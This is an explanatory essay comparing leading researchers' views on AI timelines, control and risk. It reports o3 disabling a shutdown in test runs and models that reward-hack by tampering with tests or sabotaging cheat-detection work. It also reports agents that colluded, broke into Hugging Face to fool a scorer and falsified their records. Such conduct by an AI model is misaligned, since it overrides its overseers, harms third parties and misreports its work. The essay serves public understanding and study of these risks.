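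LeCun's belief in gradual progress fits this technical picture. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI advances step by step in many separate areas, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and rule over people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). If researchers still have to invent ways for machines to perceive, remember and plan, they should produce many imperfect systems before a very capable one. This inference is weaker if AI can do the inventing itself.

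He does not always rule out language models. In June 2026 he said that improving them could be one path to human-level AI, though "kind of a slow way". By September he was saying they were not a viable path.

### Sutton's different objection

Sutton also thinks the industry has chosen the wrong route, but his objection would still apply to a language model trained on every video ever made. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he argued that an intelligent agent learns what happens when it acts, whereas a language model learns what a person did or said in some situation.

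Sutton concludes from this that a language model predicts what people would say, not what the world will do. In his view, it has no goal beyond its own output, because predicting the next piece of text changes nothing outside it. Without a goal, there is no right or wrong thing to say, so the model has nothing to learn from while it is in use. It may respond sensibly to a user's unexpected reply, but the surprise does not change what it has learned. He thinks a squirrel has most of what matters in intelligence, and that language is "a small veneer on the surface".

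Reinforcement learning supplies what he finds missing, because the agent learns from rewards that its own actions bring. Those rewards can come late, as in chess, where a player wins only at the end of the game. But the player can learn earlier by estimating the chance of winning after each move. If capturing a piece raises the estimate, the increase serves as an immediate reward for the capture. Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, the standard method for doing this.

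Patel's main objection was that developers already combine the two methods. They start with a language model, which makes sensible first attempts, and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems. Models trained this way had achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a system can calculate the consequences of assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the world. He also made the historical argument from his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, that methods which build in human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computing power. He expects language models, which absorb human knowledge from text, to lose to agents that learn from experience.

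That forecast is based on a pattern the labs can also cite in their own favor, because language models also improved through general methods and enormous computing power. Sutton acknowledged that language models are in some ways a classic case of the pattern.

In Sutton's own design, OaK (short for options and knowledge), the agent picks out important features of its situation, learns a skill for bringing each one about, and learns what tends to follow when it uses that skill. It can then plan in large steps instead of one muscle movement at a time. Sutton told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that a world model should predict such things as whether taking a job would make someone happy, and he criticised models that only simulate low-level physics. He admitted that nobody can yet build OaK in full. That month he announced a company, Oak Lab, to pursue it. Its long-term aim is an agent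 with a trillion adjustable connections that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

### The case for a few years

The researchers with short timelines argue that progress has been fast, that it shows no sign of stopping, and that AI is starting to do AI research. They can make this case without showing that language models learn as children do.

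Bengio and two co-authors of his safety report, Clare and Prunkl, argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that progress was more likely to continue than to level off. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% that year, mostly without larger training runs. They took this to mean that developers had more techniques to discover. In an interview the same month, Bengio said a timeline of five to ten years was very plausible, but that people should prepare in case it was three.

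Christiano has made the most aggressive forecast. In the autumn of 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues without slowing, and said his worst forecasting error had been to expect slower progress. The blogger thezvi (2026) quotes his reasons in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, including AI's performance on research in mathematics and computer science and new evidence about how fast Anthropic's models were improving. He also cited a test built from real freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems did about 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

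Christiano said in his Toronto lectures that much of the danger lies beyond the first year, according to the transcript in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He accepts that progress must slow eventually, but sees no evidence that it will do so in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He said that AI achieved more in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and that the same could happen in machine learning because the two fields are similar. He conceded that machine learning is messier and that experiments need scarce computing power, but companies are also putting far more money and effort into automating it than into automating mathematics.

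Amodei expects the same loop, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. He and the heads of other companies later warned, in a statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They said it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

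Hassabis is more cautious about the loop, even though he expects AGI soon. In July 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. A year later, according to Financial Express, he said its effect would probably be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution's and come ten times as fast. But he has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. When he debated Amodei at Davos in January 2026, he said that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, while progress in natural science has to wait for experiments.

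### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence for a speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own index of benchmarks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's broader estimate was that the pace had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

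METR gave several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR also gave little weight to employees' estimates that AI made them 12 times as productive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He summarised METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

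Progress can speed up without automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models came mainly from a new training method. But METR compared the past year with a period that already included the first reasoning models, so their arrival does not easily explain a further doubling.

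In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote more than 75% of its production code but that it had found no significant acceleration of its research as a whole, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). That judgement drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. About 88% of code changes still needed a person's input, and people still chose the research directions and worked out why training runs had failed.

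Google's and Anthropic's figures conflict less than their conclusions do. Google's internal index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

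If the pace of progress has doubled, as METR estimated, a person who thought AGI was ten years away at the old pace should now expect it in about five. Christiano's scenario of ten years of progress in one year would require a tenfold speed-up, so the acceleration would have to continue. During the autumn, he raised his estimate of the chance that it will from 50% to about two-thirds, while stressing that the data were poor.

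### The sceptics' predictions and the results of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as Shapira (2026) discussed in *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The “Off Switch" Debate*. This discovery contradicts Sutton's argument, made the following month, that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own output.

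A larger result followed on 26 October, when OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The theorem also settles two other central questions of analysis in every dimension: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI also published a version of the proof that a computer had checked line by line.

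Sutton could reply that these were not purely generative systems. Developers reward reasoning models for correct answers, which gives them the kind of goal he allowed for in mathematics in 2025. If so, his point about imitation may stand, but it no longer has much bearing on the systems companies build. He would also have trouble arguing that the proof-checking software did the evaluating, since OpenAI's models found the proof a day before anyone put it into checkable form. His claim is still open in fields where only an experiment can show whether an idea is right.

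LeCun has been more careful about mathematics. In Seoul, two weeks before OpenAI published its proof, he said that current AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. He had already listed code, mathematics and law among the strengths of language models in February. The exception matters a lot for forecasts of AI progress, because AI research consists mostly of mathematics, software and experiments run on computers. If language models can do original work in mathematics and software, they might help to invent the better architectures that LeCun says they lack. He would need another reason to expect the remaining work to stay slow, such as the shortage of computing power that Christiano mentions.

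LeCun's older prediction about the physical world has fared worse. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer questions about situations like this. But describing what happens to the object is still much easier than building a robot that can clear the table, and LeCun's complaint about cats concerns the harder task.

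His main forecasts cannot be judged yet. His forecast about superhuman AI runs until September 2029, and Christiano gave a one-in-three chance, so the event not happening would not prove his estimate wrong. But the results of 2026 show that doubts about how language models learn were a poor guide to what the models could achieve in fields where answers can be checked.

### How much does a timeline explain?

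Beliefs about how soon machines will surpass people explain less about researchers' views on existential risk than they first seem to. Of the six who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, five now think AGI or something beyond it could arrive within about ten years. Russell is the exception, and his case shows why the apparent link between signing and expecting AGI soon is misleading.

In 2014, more than eight years before ChatGPT, Russell, Stephen Hawking, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a newspaper article on the dangers of AI. Russell told New Scientist in March 2025 that the vast investments in scaling language models had always seemed misplaced to him. His argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) does not depend on a date. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would say it was too soon to worry. People would start work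 on a solution at once, because they could not know in advance how long it would take.

On this argument, the urgency depends on whether making AI safe will take longer than the time left. A machine 30 years away is an urgent problem if safety takes 40 years, but one five years away is not if safety takes two. Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars leaves out the time that safety requires. Russell replied that humanity is, in effect, already working hard on moving to Mars without having thought about what people will breathe there.

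LeCun's better answer is that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work. He has compared early AI safety rules to trying to make jet engines safe before anyone had invented them. The asteroid analogy does not answer this objection, because astronomers know what an asteroid is. The objection is weaker, though, if the systems that companies already sell are early versions of the dangerous ones, and LeCun and Russell's allies disagree about whether they are.

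Sutton is the opposite exception. His range of 5 to 20 years overlaps with Bengio's and Hinton's, and he is trying to build superintelligence himself. He regards succession by AI as acceptable, so he doesn't oppose the arrival of superintelligence. Schmidhuber is similar. His old extrapolation from the ever shorter gaps between great historical events points to about 2040. Neither man is alarmed, so short timelines aren't enough to produce alarm.

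Marcus and LeCun disagree about regulation, but their technical forecasts can't explain why. Both think language models will not lead to AGI, and both want systems with explicit models of the world. In The New York Times in September 2025, Marcus called the idea of imminent superintelligence a fever dream. Yet he wants the government to approve powerful models before release, while LeCun wants it to leave research alone.

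A long timeline is also a limited reason for calm. Person A from the earlier example put the risk at 18%, with a 0.9 chance that machines surpass people in the period. If A cut that chance to 0.1 and changed nothing else, the risk would fall to 2%, which is still twice the level that Bengio calls unacceptable. Over a longer period, most of the original risk would return. Someone who expects superhuman AI eventually, as LeCun does, therefore needs another reason to dismiss the danger altogether.

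A long timeline does explain why people oppose acting now. It explains why LeCun is hostile to a slowdown, Ng prefers to regulate particular uses, and Mitchell wants to concentrate on harms that already exist. Likewise, Christiano's short timeline explains why he wants action within months. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%, and in November, with more evidence of acceleration, he said it was closer to 10% than to 1%. The wording is too imprecise to measure a change, but his demands plainly became more urgent.

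It also explains why LeCun is relaxed about today's chatbots. He says that only an AI superior to humans could cause the dangers Amodei describes, and that language models are far from that. But AMI Labs is trying to build systems that do understand the world, and Alliancy observed that those seem to be the ones to worry about. LeCun's confidence in them must rest on a belief that people will be able to control them.

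## Do they disagree about how hard it is to make such machines do what people want?

LeCun expects people to control superhuman machines because people will choose what those machines want. (In this debate, a machine "wants" something if it reliably picks actions that bring it about, whether or not it feels anything.) In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals that compete for rank. Machines have no such history, so they could be very intelligent without it.

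The article set off a long argument on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

### The coffee robot

Russell replied with an example of instrumental convergence in its simplest form, a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If there is any chance that a person will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and the robot can press a button that disables the person, then the plan with the highest average reward includes pressing the button. The robot would press it because it can't deliver coffee when it is off, and it needs no hatred, ambition or fear of death to do so.

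LeCun said that he understood the argument but that it belonged in a fantasy world, where people were clever enough to build superintelligence but foolish enough to give it such an objective without safeguards. He compared it to warning that cars without brakes will kill people.

Simple algebra shows how both men could be right. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching the coffee, the person has probability *q* of switching it off, and the designers subtract a penalty *c* for disabling anyone. The robot's average reward is 1 − *q* if it leaves the person alone and 1 − *c* if it presses the button that disables them, so it presses the button whenever *c* is smaller than *q*. Russell's robot has no penalty, so it presses the button however small *q* is. But if *q* is 1%, any penalty above 0.01 would stop it.

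LeCun's safeguard therefore works against harms that the designers thought of. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute objected that there are too many possible harms to list. Zador had already given an example unintentionally when he wrote that a robot powerful enough to kill everyone could just as well protect itself by putting a force field around its off switch. Russell had answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. A penalty for hurting people would not prevent a robot from shielding its off switch.

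LeCun also argued that people could add terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaved, much as societies amend their laws. They could also build a specialised machine to stop the dangerous one, and he thought the specialist would always win if it had similar computing power. He pointed out that Facebook, where he then worked, had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as a routine correction, but Russell saw it as proof that skilled people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective.

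By this point they agreed that designers will make mistakes, but disagreed about whether there will be time to correct them. Bengio worried that more capable agents would be better at exploiting a badly chosen objective and do more damage each time. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If failure killed everyone, the remaining 0.1% chance would mean about 8 million deaths on average.

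*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* later criticised both sides for not asking how likely power-seeking is to be the best strategy, or to be what a machine learns. Russell had described the best strategy in one invented problem, but real training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to score well, which may not be the best strategy. Zador had made a similar point by comparing the murderous robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a correct answer that few people would arrive at.

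By 2025 researchers could test real systems. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model disabled the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, although nobody had told it to protect itself. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7. The result supports Russell's claim that resistance can appear without a built-in survival drive. It also shows that a simple instruction can prevent most of that resistance, though a 7% failure rate would be far too high for a machine that people might urgently need to stop.

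### LeCun's hard-wired costs

LeCun's own solution is a design he published in 2022 and now calls objective-driven AI. The machine plans with a world model, and a cost module scores each predicted result, with higher scores for worse outcomes. The machine then carries out the plan with the lowest total it can find. In simplified form:

Cost of a plan = cost of failing at the task + guardrail costs + predicted later costs

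Engineers hard-wire the guardrail costs, and training cannot change them. A separate network, the critic, learns to predict the costs that will come after the plan ends. LeCun considers this design safer than a chatbot because his machine can act only by minimising the total cost, while a chatbot's training only makes harmful answers less likely. One of his examples is a kitchen robot with a guardrail against waving its arms while it holds a knife near people.

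That guardrail is fairly easy to write because sensors can measure the distance between a knife and a person. Nobody has a formula for deception or for having too much power, so a trained network would have to recognise them, and it would sometimes be wrong. Suppose it misses one harmful plan in 10,000. If the machine's search covers a million harmful plans, about 100 of them will look harmless. If some of those also do the task better than any plan that is actually harmless, the machine will choose one of them. A more thorough search makes this more likely.

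Bengio raised a version of this problem in 2019. LeCun had suggested that if an AI system became too clever for people to set its objectives, an equally powerful system could set them. He compared this to image generators in which one network makes pictures and another judges whether they look real. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stops learning, the other network ends up making one kind of picture that the judge accepts as real.

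Hard-wiring the costs also conflicts with LeCun's earlier argument that objectives must be easy to change. The critic module in his design can learn, but a mistake in the fixed costs would remain until engineers replaced them. A machine that planned well enough could predict the replacement and treat it as an obstacle to its current objective. It would need another guardrail to keep it from resisting correction, and engineers would have to get that guardrail right from the start.

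### Russell's uncertain machines

Russell would stop giving machines fixed objectives. In *Human Compatible* he proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what they are, and learn about them from people's behaviour.

With colleagues at Berkeley, he worked out what this would mean for an off switch. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If the machine acts at once, the average value is:

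0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Switching itself off is worth 0. The machine can also propose the action and wait. A well-informed owner will allow it if it is good and switch the machine off if it is bad, so waiting is worth:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The machine gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone, because the switch lets it benefit from information that the owner has and it lacks. It therefore doesn't need a rule against disabling the switch.

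The gain shrinks if the owner has poor judgement. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*. An owner who is wrong more than a third of the time makes waiting worse than acting at once. The gain also shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, and so does the rate of human error it can tolerate:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Owner's error rate above which waiting is worse |
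|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is 99% sure would therefore overrule an owner who makes the wrong decision one time in twenty. That might be reasonable if the confidence were justified, but a machine that had learned the wrong preferences could be just as confident. A machine's confidence will also tend to rise as it watches people, so the protection may weaken over time.

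A machine could also satisfy people's preferences by changing them. Russell warned in 2019 that reinforcement learning systems that interact with people will learn to manipulate them. His proposal assumes that engineers can represent human preferences well enough to prevent this and can give a large neural network the right kind of uncertainty about those preferences. The off-switch calculation shows why that uncertainty would be useful, but not how to train a network to have it.

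### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio wants to avoid giving the machine goals in the first place. In 2025 he and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", the kind of system that LawZero is trying to build. One part of it invents theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions and attaches a probability to each answer.

The system treats what people write as evidence to be explained. It would assign separate probabilities to the claim that many people say a drug works and the claim that the drug does work. Its training rewards accurate probabilities, not the consequences of its answers, so in theory it has no reason to protect itself or acquire resources.

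Bengio also wants to use the Scientist AI as a guard for ordinary AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if that chance was above a limit. The limit would have to be very strict. At one in a million, a million separate actions, each just below the limit, would together have about a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once.

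The proposal assumes that engineers can keep prediction separate from action. But someone could build an agent from the predictor by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out each answer. The guard also has to be accurate in situations unlike its training data, including those a capable agent has found because the guard misjudges them.

Critics doubt that the plan is as technically sound as Bengio suggests. They also think it may arrive too late, because the leading models are improving quickly and are very expensive to match. In an April 2026 interview, Bengio called it absurd for companies to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors.

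### Hinton's maternal machines

Hinton doubts that people could stay in charge of something much smarter than they are. Fortune reported in August 2025 that the only example he can find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. In the future he envisions, AI systems are the mothers and people are the babies. According to Zhao (2025), he expects technology executives to dislike this idea because they assume people must remain in control.

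He thinks such an AI would keep its instinct for the same reason that most mothers would refuse to give theirs up, even if it made life easier. Instrumental convergence supports him. A machine that cared about people could predict that it would neglect them if it stopped caring, so it would have a reason to keep the instinct. But the same reasoning would give a machine a reason to keep a badly made instinct. If developers built a machine that cared about people's safety but not their freedom, it might resist their attempts to fix it.

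LeCun responded in August 2025 that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of objective-driven AI, and named submission to humans and empathy as two guardrails he would hard-wire. So the two men want fairly similar machines, but they disagree about how confident anyone should be of getting one. According to a transcript in The Singju Post, Hinton told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in 2025 that LeCun believes people will always be in control because they build the machines. Hinton himself said that nobody has ever dealt with anything smarter than people, and that anyone who claims to know what will happen is "talking nonsense".

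### Does training reward help or high scores?

Companies already train neural networks without any of these designs, by rewarding good results. Christiano argues that this rewards high scores rather than real help. A model can score well without helping whenever the grader can't tell the difference. For example, a program may pass its tests because it works properly or because the model that wrote it tampered with them. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking.

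In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, Christiano described how failing to make AI do what people want could lead to disaster. People might build more and more of the economy around things that are easy to measure, until they could no longer steer it towards what they care about. Training might also produce systems that seek influence, because influence helps with many tasks and such systems would behave well while anyone was checking. According to 24 Chasa, he warned in his November 2026 lecture that future agents might see people as obstacles to their goals.

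Reports from the laboratories confirm the first step of this argument, that training can teach models to cheat. In March 2025 OpenAI described a reasoning model that had learned during training to pass coding tests without doing the work, for instance by making a program exit before the tests ran. The model often stated its plan in its written reasoning. When researchers penalised it for stating the plan, it learned to stop doing so but continued to cheat.

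In November 2025 Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks could make a model misbehave in other ways. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. After learning to cheat, the model did worse on unrelated tests of honesty and cooperation. When asked to help with software for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time, though nobody had trained it to do so.

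The same study found a simple and surprisingly effective fix. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This partly supports LeCun's view that engineers can fix problems as they appear. It does less to address Christiano's view, because the researchers had deliberately created the problem and knew how to measure it.

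Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI said it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had seen in training. But some still slipped through, especially as the models became more capable and their training tasks more complex. If that continues, developers will find it hardest to catch cheating in the systems where it matters most.

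### Would a superintelligent machine be so stupid?

Mitchell doubts that a truly intelligent machine would pursue a goal in such a destructive way. Around the time of the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, she argued that a machine that surpassed people at everything would also surpass them at understanding what people mean. It would know that someone who asks for coffee doesn't want anyone killed to get it. In her view, a machine without that common sense would not be superintelligent, and people should have little trouble defeating it.

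The debate did little to test this idea. LeCun argued that AI poses no existential threat because engineers will solve the problems as they build it. Bengio and Tegmark argued that people must recognise the threat to solve those problems. In the discussion of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, one reader recalled Mitchell dismissing talk of the risk as "ungrounded speculation", partly because earlier fears about technology had been overblown. The share of the audience that thought AI research posed an existential threat fell from 67% to 64%.

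Later that year, Ng gave GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and reminded it that people cause them. The model suggested measures such as a publicity campaign and never used the command. This was one informal test of a system much weaker than those in dispute, but the result was what Mitchell's argument predicts.

Hinton now accepts part of her argument. In September 2026 he used the same example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He said a moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, but a "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

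Hinton still thinks there is a danger, because understanding what people want is different from caring about it. A successful fraudster understands what the victim wants. According to Ma, Hinton said that current systems mainly pursue whatever goal they have, not human well-being. He added that even a benevolent superintelligence might take control from people, because that would often be the way to get things done.

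Mitchell's argument therefore works against the idea of a machine that misunderstands its instructions, but it doesn't rule out one that understands them and acts against them, though such a machine was mostly hypothetical in 2023.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was running its models through cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI allowed two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate.

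Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of them had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already found other ways to get the right answers, but they expected the scoring program to check their methods, although OpenAI had never switched that check on. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

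LeCun said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and called such incidents "totally preventable", according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Știrile ProTV reported that Hinton compared the break-in to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He saw the break-in as a warning and expected the AI equivalent of Chernobyl by the end of 2027, perhaps a large blackout or a week-long failure of the financial system. But he thought people were still in control, according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*.

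Hinton could accept everything LeCun says about bad engineering and still call the incident a warning. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island is a comparable case. A stuck valve, confusing instruments and badly prepared operators led to it, and the official inquiry put much of the blame on people and organisations. Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether the agents' behaviour was itself a problem, or only their containment.

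The evidence about containment supports LeCun's view. Forlini reported that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and that the company took about a week to discover its agents were responsible. The test also encouraged cheating. Of the exercises the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from the hardest 22%. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that the large share of impossible exercises was itself a significant cause of the agents' behaviour, because such tasks are known to provoke cheating.

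His claim that the agents did what people asked is much weaker. The exercises told them to use a particular method, which did not include breaking into another company's computers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents described the attack in their written reasoning as unethical and outside their task. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active in the group when the attack began quickly joined in. At least 7% of the records the investigators examined also contained signs that agents had falsified parts of them, apparently to deceive the scoring program rather than people.

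LeCun could say that by "asked" he meant what the training and the test rewarded, which was a passing score. That would make his statement more accurate, but it would also make it the same as Christiano's complaint that systems learn to pursue the score instead of what people intended.

The incident also weakens Mitchell's argument, because these agents could describe what people would object to and did it anyway. She could fairly reply that they were far from superintelligent, or that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acts as it does. But neither reply is a reason to expect more intelligent systems to be more obedient.

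Nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that the agents wanted to dominate anyone, which fits both what LeCun and Zador wrote in 2019 and Russell's reply that harmful behaviour doesn't require such a drive. Neither side had predicted that agents would help one another at their own risk, which a coffee robot that cared only about its own coffee would not do. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group.

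In 2019, LeCun told Russell that no good design existed for a machine that could invent new strategies for achieving an objective in the real world. The agents of 2026 did this over several days. LeCun's idea of using one AI system to police another also looks harder to carry out than it did. The investigators had so many records to read that they relied on an OpenAI model, a version of which had taken part in the incident. One of the model's analyses failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, although the investigators saw no evidence that the model had been unclear on purpose.

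Better engineering has not yet solved the problem either. In late September OpenAI disclosed further break-ins, some of which happened after it had added safeguards, according to Ma. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. LeCun may be right that the whole industry is bad at security, but then his remedy depends on companies learning to do something that several of them have already failed to do.

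Overall, the findings favour LeCun on how the agents got out and Christiano and Hinton on why they tried. They don't show how the agents came to behave this way, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to exclude the agents' training from the investigation. They also don't show how close the incident came to a takeover. Cotra's personal view was that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, it felt more than halfway there, but there is no agreed scale for judging this. The agents made little effort to hide from people, though she expected that future agents might try to.

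### Where the twelve stand

Few of the twelve have given a probability that alignment will fail, so this table shows only the general direction of their views.

| Researcher | Can people make superhuman AI do what they want? | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Nobody knows how yet | AI that cares about people |
| Bengio | Not yet, if it is an agent | AI that predicts but doesn't act |
| Russell | Not with fixed objectives | Machines unsure of human wishes |
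| Christiano | Not reliably with current training | Time and better methods |
| Amodei | Probably, but failure is a real danger | Studying models' inner workings, training their character, monitoring |
| Hassabis | Yes, with enough time | Research and cooperation |
| LeCun | Yes, more easily than people control each other | Hard-wired objectives |
| Ng | Yes, and current methods work fairly well (2023) | Continued engineering |
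| Mitchell | Doubts that such a machine would misread people | Common sense as part of intelligence |
| Marcus | Not if it is a language model | Systems with explicit rules and knowledge |
| Sutton | Thinks control is the wrong aim | Good upbringing, as with children |
| Schmidhuber | No clear answer | — |

The two company heads are more hopeful than the other signers of the 2023 statement on extinction, though both think the difficulty depends heavily on the pace of development. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he did not accept the argument that training inevitably produces power-seeking, but he thought models were unpredictable and could go wrong in many odd ways, some of them dangerous. In September he called for a slowdown and warned that unchecked progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems, Mediafax reported. Hassabis said at Davos in January that researchers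 could solve the technical problem if they had enough time and worked together.

Marcus is closer to the worried researchers on this question than his 3% estimate suggests. He has long argued that language models can't reliably follow rules, including rules against causing harm. He still puts the risk low, partly because he doubts that such models will become powerful enough to take over. Ng, by contrast, is calm because he thinks the safeguards already work reasonably well.

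The question doesn't fit Sutton's or Schmidhuber's views. Sutton has compared giving AI good values to raising children, who eventually make their own decisions, and he objects to attempts to control AI's goals. Schmidhuber has spent decades working on artificial curiosity, which lets systems set their own problems, and he expects advanced AI to follow its own interests. In his best-known public statements, he doesn't say how hard it would be to keep such systems obedient.

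LeCun and Russell hold much the same views as in 2019, but Bengio has changed his. He wrote in 2019 that it was unclear whether people could solve the problem, but reasonable to think they eventually would. He also wrote that such machines were "not for tomorrow". He now wants companies to stop releasing models that could evade human control. Over the same years he has come to expect such machines sooner, so he may have changed his view as much because he sees less time to solve the problem as because he finds it harder.

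## Do they trust the companies and governments in charge?

A researcher who thinks nobody yet knows how to control superhuman AI could still be calm if they trusted the people in charge to wait until somebody did. Few of the twelve have that much trust, and the rest distrust different people for different reasons. One may think the heads of AI companies don't care about the danger, while another may think they care but competition keeps them from acting on it. Each researcher also has to judge whether governments would make things better or worse.

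In February 2026, Russell told the news agency AFP that he believed the heads of the main AI companies wanted to disarm but could not do it alone, because their investors would replace them. He blamed governments for letting the AI race go on.

Hinton is harsher about some of the same people. In the autumn of 2026 he told The Guardian that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks but would "rather have the money", according to Tom's Guide. Altman had said in September that the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing because it understood the scale of its responsibility. Hinton found it extremely worrying that Altman ran one of the leading companies, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Poate că ne-ar fi fost mai bine fără IA”*.

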